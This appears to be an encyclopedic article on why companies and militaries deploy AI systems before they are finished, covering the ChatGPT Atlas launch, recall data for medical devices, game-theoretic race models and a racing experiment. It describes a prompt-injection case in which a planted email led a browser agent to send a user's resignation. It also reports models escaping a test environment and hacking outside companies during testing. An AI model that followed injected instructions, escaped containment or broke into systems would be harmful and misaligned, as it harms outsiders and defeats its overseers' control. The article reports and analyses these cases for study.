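# Commercial and Military Pressure to Deploy AI Systems Before They Are Finished

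## What counts as an unfinished AI system, and where the pressure comes from

Since the 1950s, companies and armed forces have released AI systems to buyers, users and soldiers before the systems did what their makers had promised, or before anyone had checked that they were safe. Competition, investors and war all give people reasons to hurry. People disagree about how much harm the hurry causes, and some defend early release because ordinary use turns up faults that testing misses.

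A recent commercial case is ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser that OpenAI launched on 21 October 2025. In its "agent mode", an AI model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Such agents have a known weakness called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if the user had written them. In a post at launch, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company had tested the browser extensively against such attacks, but he called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem". Nolan (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* that the launch put OpenAI in more direct competition with Google, Microsoft and the start-up Perplexity, which already had an AI browser. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection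 attacks* (2025) described a new class of attack that the company's automated attacker had found. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

From here on, an unfinished system means one that someone offers, sells or uses before it meets the requirements or passes the tests that its maker or buyer set for it. Atlas was unfinished by the standard of Stuckey's stated long-term goal, an agent that users could trust like a competent, security-aware colleague. But Stuckey mentioned no launch test that the browser had failed, and it may well have met whatever standard OpenAI set for the launch.

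### Four situations

A company may promote a system before it works. Apple demonstrated a personalised version of its voice assistant Siri at its 2024 developers' conference and advertised it from September with the iPhone 16, then delayed the features in March 2025 and pulled the advertisements. Bloomberg had reported that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when the promotion began, according to Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises*. Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action (MacRumors, *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action*, 2026) without admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2026). Buyers lost money, but the features could not injure anyone because they had not been released.

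Selling a system before anyone has validated it is more dangerous, because people rely on it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall records. Nearly all such devices reach the market by a route that does not require makers to test them on patients first. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of clearance. The devices had satisfied the regulator, so they were unfinished only by the standard of a hospital that wants evidence from patients before it relies on a diagnosis.

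It is hard for outsiders to establish whether a developer released a system before completing its tests. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report, although the company had pledged at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it had finished its tests before release and that the report was "forthcoming". The public could see that the report was missing, but this is weaker evidence of an unfinished system than missing tests would be.

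Finally, a developer may run a model internally before containing it. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during that test. Anthropic said its model Claude was running without the safety monitoring applied to public versions when it hacked three companies during testing. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports both admissions. Both incidents harmed outsiders, and neither required a public release.

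### Basic terms

The word "deploy" causes confusion here. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of models inside companies, found that the term could cover more than public release in most of the cases it examined, and sometimes explicitly covered internal use. Using separate words for public release and internal use avoids this confusion.

*Release* means making a system available to people outside the organisation that built it. It can happen by degrees. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, access for approved users only, and hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's computers.

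*Internal use* is a developer's use of its own unreleased model for real work, such as writing code or doing research. Outsiders know little about it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that developers have no standard procedure for reporting on these models.

*Containment* means limiting what a model can reach or affect during training, testing or internal use, such as by cutting a test machine off from the internet or withholding passwords. Containment protects people who have never heard of the model and have no contract with its developer.

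The *evaluation window* is the time testers have with a model before the decision to release it. Outside testers get one only if the developer agrees. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, an Axios article, reports that some outside testers said their windows had shrunk from weeks to days.

A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. The safety report missing for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example. A system card is often the fullest public record of what testers found, and the company writes it about its own product.

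A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the framework may require stronger safeguards against misuse before release. Of all public documents, safety frameworks come closest to defining when a model is ready.

### Why "finished" is hard to define

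The developer of a language model trains it on a great deal of data and then has to find out what it can do, whereas engineers can check a bridge against a specification written before it was built. Tests only sample the model's abilities, so a model that fails to do something dangerous in a test may still do it for a user who asks differently or gives it better tools.

The conditions of use are also open-ended. OpenAI observed that a browser agent can meet hostile instructions in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and any web page, and concluded that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Some abilities have no good test. In early 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the company answered in part by citing proxy tests, because it has no definitive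 way to measure how well a model works on its own over long periods. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, referring to the same published documents, replied that OpenAI's criteria were not ambiguous and that the company had not followed its own plan. Models also learn to recognise tests, the former evaluator Lawrence Chan told Axios, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

If "unfinished" means falling short of the maker's own standard, a maker can call any product finished by lowering that standard or never writing one down. The definition therefore has to include buyers' requirements and public promises as well. It cannot include every remaining flaw, because all systems would then be unfinished. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its safeguards "are incomplete, may be outdated in light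 of evolving threat models", and any honest developer would have to say something similar. It is more useful to ask whether the developer knew about a particular gap and why it deployed the system anyway.

### Commercial incentives

Being first is worth money because an early product can win users and build habits that later entrants must overcome. A company that arrives late, as OpenAI did with its browser, therefore has reason to hurry. Economists study this trade-off with race models, in which rivals can move faster by taking less care. In October 2026, in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, Anthropic said that its success depends largely on developing the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (quoted by Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).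 In a close reading of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as a statement that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to rivals if it fails to automate AI research (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Lawyers fill a prospectus with every risk they can think of, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so these passages are good evidence that Anthropic recognises the pressure but not that it has given way to it.

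Investors and fixed costs make delay expensive. According to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Goldman Sachs expects spending on AI to exceed $7 trillion over five years, and developers will have to earn a profit on that investment. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. But by Mowshowitz's count, the company still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, enough to fund a long delay. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public benefit. It gives a company owned by the founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders on those matters and have to exert influence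 through the share price.

Anthropic warned that clients can cut their usage at short notice, and some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. The risk of losing customers affects safeguards as much as launch dates, because a safeguard that interrupts legitimate work annoys paying customers. In September 2026 Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions in its new models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's warning at the same time that the safeguards on its Astra model might stop legitimate tasks by mistake. Anthropic's safeguards may have intervened less because they were looser or because they were more accurate, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

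The need to keep staff is the most ambiguous of the commercial pressures. Researchers like to work with the strongest models, so a company that holds back may fear losing them to one that does not. But a company can also lose people by going too fast, and known departures often fit this pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, and in November 2026 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they feared executives would choose profits over safety (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

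### Military incentives, and how they differ

A defence ministry competes with other states, and falling behind one may mean losing a war. Speed is central to the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, and that September President Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Ministries usually have to estimate a rival's progress from incomplete intelligence, and if they overestimate it, they hurry as much as they would if the estimate were correct.

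During a war, commanders compare an unfinished system with whatever their troops have now, and delaying it for another round of tests can itself lead to deaths. This is the best military argument for early fielding, and it is sometimes correct.

Budgets and careers can push defence ministries to rush systems into use even without a military threat. Legislatures commonly approve defence spending one year at a time, so a programme with no results by the next budget risks cancellation. Officers often run a programme for only a few years. Fielding a system in that time helps them get promoted, while its faults may appear only after a successor takes over. Both motives are plausible given how ministries work, but judging their strength requires evidence from actual programmes.

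The commercial and military cases differ in how much choice the people harmed had. Most people harmed by a faulty commercial product chose to use it, although Hugging Face did not, and patients rarely choose their hospital's software. Soldiers use what their army issues, and civilians near a target have no say.

Consumers can also refuse a system more easily than soldiers, who generally cannot wait for the next version. A supplier can refuse a military customer but risks being penalized for it. Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon to use its models for every lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*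 (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in the lawsuit that followed, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Governments can also halt a release. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took the models offline.

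These cases also differ in secrecy. Anyone could download Atlas and attack it, and the FDA publishes recalls, but armed forces can classify both their test results and their failures. Internal use at an AI company is more like the military case. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts it with drug development, where companies must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing, whereas outsiders learn about an internal model only what its developer decides to tell them. Holding a model back from release therefore takes it out of public view, but the commercial reasons to use it remain, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

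### What would show that pressure caused a failure?

When a system fails soon after an early release, pressure is only one possible cause. Its makers may not have known about the fault, or the design may have been so poor that another year of work would have changed nothing. To blame pressure, an investigator would have to show that the people in charge knew about the fault or the missing test, that they went ahead because of pressure from a rival, investor, customer or commander, and that more time would have let them catch the fault or reduce the damage. Evidence that similar organisations under less pressure failed less often would strengthen the case.

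Claims of ignorance need careful scrutiny, because pressure to deploy can cause the ignorance. A manager who cancels a test to meet a deadline can truthfully say afterwards that nobody knew about the problem, so the investigator has to ask who decided not to test for it.

Atlas meets only part of this standard. OpenAI knew about prompt injection and launched into a crowded market, but no public document links the launch date to a competitor. According to OpenAI, more time would not have solved the problem. Still, two more months with the automated attacker would probably have removed some of the attacks it later found.

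Recall data for AI medical devices are consistent with commercial pressure to launch early, but they don't prove it. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. After adjustment for validation, clearance year and medical specialty, the odds of recall were 5.9 times as high for their devices as for those of private firms. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push for faster launches, and call for further study. Another possible explanation is that listed companies sell more units, since faults are more likely to be discovered in widely used devices. The link between recalls and missing clinical evidence is also uncertain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 903 devices, reports recalls for 7.8% of devices without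 a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other features, the estimated one-year risk for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost entirely.

Other kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the question. Formal models can show when a rational competitor would cut corners, and researchers use experiments and expert surveys to test whether people behave that way or expect others to. With statistics from drug approval and weapons buying, they can compare many decisions made with and without a deadline or an early start. Project histories and accident investigations can establish what particular people knew and who set the date. Faults found in use bear on whether waiting would have helped. Company records and military orders sometimes state the motive, but the people who wrote them knew that investors,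 courts or superiors might read them.

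## Economic and game-theoretic models of early release

Economists of software have studied when a firm should stop testing and start selling, and researchers who build race models have studied what happens to safety when several developers want to be first. The developers in these formal models know the risks, so if they still cut corners, ignorance is not the cause. The models cannot show how often real developers behave this way, and their results depend on the modelers' assumptions.

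### Why software firms sell first and fix later

A carmaker with a faulty brake has to repair every car, but a software firm writes a patch once and distributes copies for almost nothing. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, used this difference to model a firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. They found that a larger market gives the firm a reason to release earlier, with more bugs, and patch later. In markets for physical goods, market size has no effect on quality.

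Suppose a firm can release a program now or test it for another six months. Releasing now earns $10 more per customer for the additional six months of use. The extra bugs cost the firm $15 per customer in refunds and lower prices, so without a patch, early release loses $5 per customer. A patch costs $1 million to write and prevents $12 of the $15 loss. With the patch, early release gains $7 per customer, minus the $1 million, so the firm releases now only if it has more than about 143,000 customers. It would lose $300,000 with 100,000 customers and gain $6 million with a million.

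If the product were physical and each repair cost $8, the maker would lose $1 per unit by releasing early, so it would wait whether it expected to sell 100,000 units or a million.

Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, even though its customers have nowhere else to go. One reason may be that a monopolist keeps its price high and so has fewer customers to share the cost of a patch. In the example, if 100,000 people buy at the monopoly price and 200,000 would buy at a lower one, the monopolist waits, although early release to 200,000 people would produce a net gain of $400,000.

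In an earlier working paper with the same title, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a competing firm and found that the firm with the more valuable product always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the firm also invests more in patching. In the example, suppose that waiting would cost the firm another $4 per customer because a rival would release first. The firm with 100,000 customers now gains $100,000 by releasing immediately. Some of this hurry is good for customers, since a monopolist waits too long.

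AI developers often sell hosted access to their models instead of copies. In *Patching the Cloud*, Choudhary and Zhang (2015) compared a vendor that hosts its software for customers with one whose customers run it themselves. They found that the hosting vendor does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller proportion of them, even though it pays a larger share of the costs that defects cause. It also earns a higher profit than the other vendor. Making a developer pay for more of its faults therefore does not guarantee a later launch.

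Users can also do some of the testing. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) models a firm in which only its own testers look for bugs before release. After release, bugs are found faster as more people use the product and report errors, but the firm also loses goodwill in proportion to the number of bugs multiplied by the number of users. August and Niculescu found that a firm should sometimes delay release when its users become better at reporting errors.

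### Racing to the precipice

The software models assume that a bad release costs money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race in which a bad release is a disaster for everyone. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

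Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety S, the follower can do one of two things:

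- It can stay behind. The leader wins and succeeds with probability S, which is worth S(1 − e) to the follower.
- It can overtake. To close the gap it has to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by D. It then wins and succeeds with probability S − D, which is worth S − D.

The follower stays behind as long as S(1 − e) is at least S − D, which simplifies to S ≤ D/e. The leader therefore sets its safety, S, at D/e, or at 1 if D/e is greater than 1. With a lead, D, of 0.2, it chooses a safety of 0.8 when enmity, e, is 0.25, 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, and 0.2 when enmity is 1. The risk of disaster rises from 20% to 60% to 80%, although the technology and the lead are the same in all three cases.

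The danger in this race comes from competitive pressure alone, since nobody in it is ignorant or careless. At full enmity the leader knows that it is running an 80% risk, but if it raised its safety to 0.5, the follower would overtake it with a safety of 0.3. The formula also suggests that a government in a military race may take fewer precautions than a company with the same lead. A company that loses a product launch can usually sell something else, which keeps its enmity low, while a government that expects a rival to use AI to conquer it may have an enmity close to 1.

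### When information makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about their capabilities. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities fall at random within a range. When the range is wide, capability affects the result more than skimping on safety does.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
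|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that does not know its position in the race cannot tell whether taking fewer precautions will change the result, so doing so would mean accepting a definite extra risk for an uncertain gain. If it knows it is slightly behind, it can work out exactly how much safety to give up to win, and the leader has to respond. Learning that it is far ahead does reassure a leader, but in the first row both teams were already choosing complete safety without this information, so having it could only reduce safety.

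Full information can sometimes reduce the danger. In the second row, a team that knows only that it is weak takes large risks even when its rival is weaker still, and it would take fewer if it knew the rival's position. Extra teams increase the danger when everybody knows all the capabilities or nobody knows any. But they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that took large risks is then less likely to win.

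### Developers who copy their rivals

Real developers may not calculate their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models them as imitating whoever is doing well. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move k times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose all their gains. A third type starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. In any round, an unsafe developer may also be found out, and then nobody uses its product and it earns nothing for that round.

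Suppose first that the final prize is close and worth far more than any income along the way. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it and reach it k times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Both are therefore better off safe when k(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/k. But an unsafe developer always reaches the prize before a safe one, so unsafe behaviour still spreads by imitation when p is below the higher threshold of 1 − 1/(3k).

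If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is above 78%, developers learn to be safe without regulation. When it is below 33%, they take the risk and on average gain from it. Between the two thresholds, they would all be better off safe, but they become unsafe by imitating one another. Han and colleagues conclude that rules requiring safety would help only in this middle range. With more competitors, the upper threshold rises because a single unsafe developer is enough to win the race, and the range in which developers choose safety by themselves disappears.

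When the prize is far off, developers depend on income from their current products. Whether an unsafe product is detected then matters more than speed, since a product that nobody will use earns nothing. Han and colleagues found that in some of these slow races, developers are too cautious and more risk-taking would increase welfare.

The model measures welfare as the average payoff of the developers in the race. Even when a setback can spread, it affects only other racers. The calculation leaves out patients and bystanders, so the advice to leave low-risk races alone does not apply to AI systems that can injure outsiders. Real people may also respond less to the size of the risk than the model assumes, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found.

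### Firms that can slow down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed, g, below that maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The race has no finish line. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and fall at a rate β as its rival's does.

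The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a number that summarises how dangerous an all-out race would be. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium, but racing at full speed whatever the rival does is not. Between these limits, both are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on how it expects the other to respond.

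One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples sets g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1, and uses a hazard of 0.9. Relative to its initial rate of profit, each firm expects to earn 0.40 if both keep pace with safety and 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down for a while, against a rival that never does, expects only 0.340. Neither firm therefore has a reason to hold back alone if its rival is committed to racing, even though both would earn more if both held back.

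Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that develops a model internally can build up a lead before its rival sees the model and responds. When the risk is moderate, restraint lasts only if the rival sees the model soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in outside evaluators who report on internal models. The firms in their model can watch each other and retaliate, so they can use this information to enforce restraint. Armstrong and colleagues find that information is dangerous because the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, and can use knowledge of a rival's position only to decide how much safety to cut.

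Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. In this model the first developer to deploy takes almost everything, and a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally. Because a developer would suffer the same harm from a catastrophe whether it or its rival deployed first, even the prospect of a larger catastrophe does not slow the race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found instead that restraint can be stable if the harm from an AI disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's explanation for the difference is that they modelled the choice before a race begins, whereas in Tan's model the rival is already accelerating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead two states to a moratorium.

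The disagreement is about whether one side's restraint changes what the other side does. Holding back makes both sides safer if the rival would slow down too, but if the rival will deploy anyway, it means losing the race without avoiding the catastrophe.

### Is safety always slower, and is there one prize?

Precautions do not always slow development, although Armstrong and colleagues and Han and colleagues both assume that they do. August and Niculescu cite figures for software organisations ranked by how well they manage development. The lowest-ranked averaged 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code and the highest-ranked 1.05, so a well-run firm can have fewer bugs to remove before launch. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) treats performance and safety as separate qualities that a developer can invest in. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum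 LessWrong, objected to Armstrong and colleagues' model on the grounds that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective at all.

The objection holds for some precautions. A browser agent vulnerable to prompt injection works poorly, so fixing the vulnerability improves the product. Other precautions, such as isolating a model during tests or refusing to help with weapons, protect people who are not customers. These take time and give most buyers nothing they would notice, so the assumption is reasonable for these precautions.

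A single prize fits ordinary AI products badly, because a company that loses one launch can compete again with its next version. Fudenberg and Koh's model, with its continuing profits, fits them better. A single prize may fit a race between states to build an AI far more capable than people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some writers expect whichever state builds one first to dominate the world. Others think that spying would soon remove the advantage, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent AI. Even if the first state would gain no lasting advantage, a government that believes there is a single prize will still race for it.

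### Harm that a patch cannot undo

Selling first and fixing later makes sense only if the fix works and comes in time. Some faults, such as prompt injection, may never have a complete fix. If the patch in the earlier example prevented only $4 of the $15 loss, early release would lose the firm $1 per customer even before counting the cost of the patch, so the firm would wait regardless of the size of its market.

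Other harm is permanent by the time the patch arrives. In 1991, an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, a day before corrected software arrived for the Patriot missile battery there. Suppose that early release in the example also causes permanent injuries worth $8 per customer before the patch is ready. The $7 gain per customer becomes a $1 loss. With a million customers, early release now costs society $2 million, including the patch, instead of gaining it $6 million. A larger market, which previously strengthened the case for early release, now increases the loss.

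If the injured people are outsiders who cannot make the firm pay, the firm still expects to gain $6 million, so it releases the system. Competitive pressure is then harmful, because a rival that is catching up gives the firm another reason to hurry, and the firm bears none of the losses that would deter it.

Permanent harm also makes information more valuable before release than after it, because a firm that waits can still release later, while releasing may cause injuries that it cannot undo. A developer can correct a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

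Waiting also has a drawback, because some risks appear only in use. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied how quickly society should adopt a technology when it can learn about the dangers over time. They found that adoption should be gradual, and that faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Staged release follows similar reasoning, since it limits how many people are exposed while evidence comes in. It offers much less protection against a fault that could let a single early user cause a catastrophe.

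### Liability and demanding customers

Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out courts and customers, but they are easy to add. Suppose that a winner whose AI causes a disaster incurs a penalty L, measured in units of the value of winning. The leader can then set its safety at (D + L + LD)/(e + L), again capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, a penalty equal to the value of winning raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.7. To overtake, the follower would have to accept a safety of 0.5, which gives it an even chance of the prize or the penalty and is worth no more to it than staying behind. At the same lead and enmity, a penalty four times the value of winning allows the leader complete safety.

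Tan also finds that liability can end the dangerous part of the race if it reaches twice the harm that a catastrophe would do to each competitor. Sharing the prize also works, because competitors then have less to lose by finishing behind. Tan argues that the threat of liability would deter developers even though nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts, since a developer cannot know in advance whether a failure would be survivable. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so beyond that point a larger penalty adds no deterrence unless it also threatens the people in charge. A government that expects to lose a war has even less reason to worry about damages.

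When customers value reliability, safety puts a team at less of a disadvantage. Suppose their preference for safe systems offsets half of the speed a team loses by taking precautions. The follower then has to give up 0.4 of safety to overcome a lead of 0.2, and at full enmity the leader can double its safety to 0.4. If customers offset all of the lost speed, both teams would choose complete safety. But customers can reward only the reliability they can see. They will notice if a browser agent sends the wrong email, but not that a model carries a small risk of disaster, and few will pay extra to protect strangers.

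## Experiments and expert surveys on competitive pressure

Formal race models describe what a calculating or imitating developer would do. To find out how people behave, researchers have paid volunteers to race each other and watched AI specialists play the roles of company and government leaders. They have also asked experts how much harm they expect competition to cause.

### An AI race played for money

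Fernández Domingos and Han recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and matched them in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid better. Two safe players earned 1 unit of play money each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

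Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand with a choice among six bets, to help predict unsafe choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. The table shows how often players chose unsafe development from the second round on, and what two players could expect to earn if both made the same choice throughout.

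| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Earnings each, both always safe | Earnings each, both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

In the 90% group, two players who were always unsafe would lose almost everything, yet players still chose unsafe development more than half the time. They had some reason to, because a winner-take-all prize makes a small amount of unsafe development very profitable. If a rival is always safe and the game lasts nine rounds, a player who chooses unsafe development just once wins the whole prize with a setback risk of only 10%, even in the 90% group. That is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe.

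The 10% group's results are harder to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added the group after seeing that players in the other two groups did not behave as the original model predicted. Players in the 10% group chose unsafe development significantly more often in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for age, sex, nationality and willingness to gamble. South Africans made up 69% of this group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, so the group's makeup may explain some of the difference.

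### Reacting to a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. They had not planned these analyses in advance, so the findings are weaker, because a researcher who tries enough comparisons will find some pattern by chance.

Players tended to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and this was the clearest pattern in the results. For players who had just chosen safe development themselves and whose position in the race was average, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002, in the fullest regression). This would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development to 65%.

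The effect was smaller in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others. The coefficient was 0.28, which multiplies the odds by 1.3, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

The evidence is weaker for the finding that gave the paper its title, that falling behind makes people reckless. The coefficient for each step of lead was −0.296, so a player one step further behind had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing unsafe development, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). It also applies only after a round in which both players were safe.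 For a player who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the coefficients add up to +0.17 per step of lead, so players who were further ahead made slightly more unsafe choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people also often copy a rival in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which is not a race. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. The players in the race experiment may have copied their rivals because they were afraid of losing, or they may simply have been treating their rivals as their rivals had treated them.

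The experiment also gives reason for caution about the formal models. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. When success strongly influenced which strategies the simulated players copied, unsafe development almost disappeared at a maximum risk of 90%, but real players chose it 56% of the time. The version of the simulation that best fitted the real players' behavior assumed that success had very little influence on which strategies people copied, and that they often switched at random.

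### A rival in every game

The biggest gap in Fernández Domingos and Han's design is the lack of a group without competition. Every player had a rival and could win the same prize. To measure the effect of racing, they would have needed a group that developed the technology alone, or one that shared the prize equally whoever was ahead. Without one, it is impossible to tell how many unsafe choices were due to the race and how many to the higher pay in each round.

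A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk. Companies whose faults harm outsiders have less reason to be careful, but some people who would risk £2 of their own money would not risk a stranger's health. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger.

The players were not AI developers either. Their average age was 28.5, and they could earn a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes' work. They knew the exact risk of a setback, which no AI developer does, and they had no regulator or reputation to worry about.

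### Earlier contest experiments

Economists have run experiments on contests since the 1980s, and some of these varied conditions that the race experiment held constant. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review, people often take bigger risks when the contest is closer to winner-take-all, when they have little chance of winning, or when a gamble could improve their position relative to others. This supports the idea that the structure of a contest can cause risk-taking. However, the effect varies with the rules, gender, a person's current rank and whether they won or lost earlier contests.

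These experiments are a poor guide to safety, because few of them let players speed up development by taking on a risk that builds over time. In most of them, taking a risk was more like making a bet at long odds than skipping a test. The closest precedent in the review is a patent-race experiment by Zizzo (2002), in which players competed repeatedly under uncertainty about the technology.

### Playing the leaders of companies and states

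Role-play exercises involve people who know much more about AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies trying to build AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. Three of the game's designers ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so.

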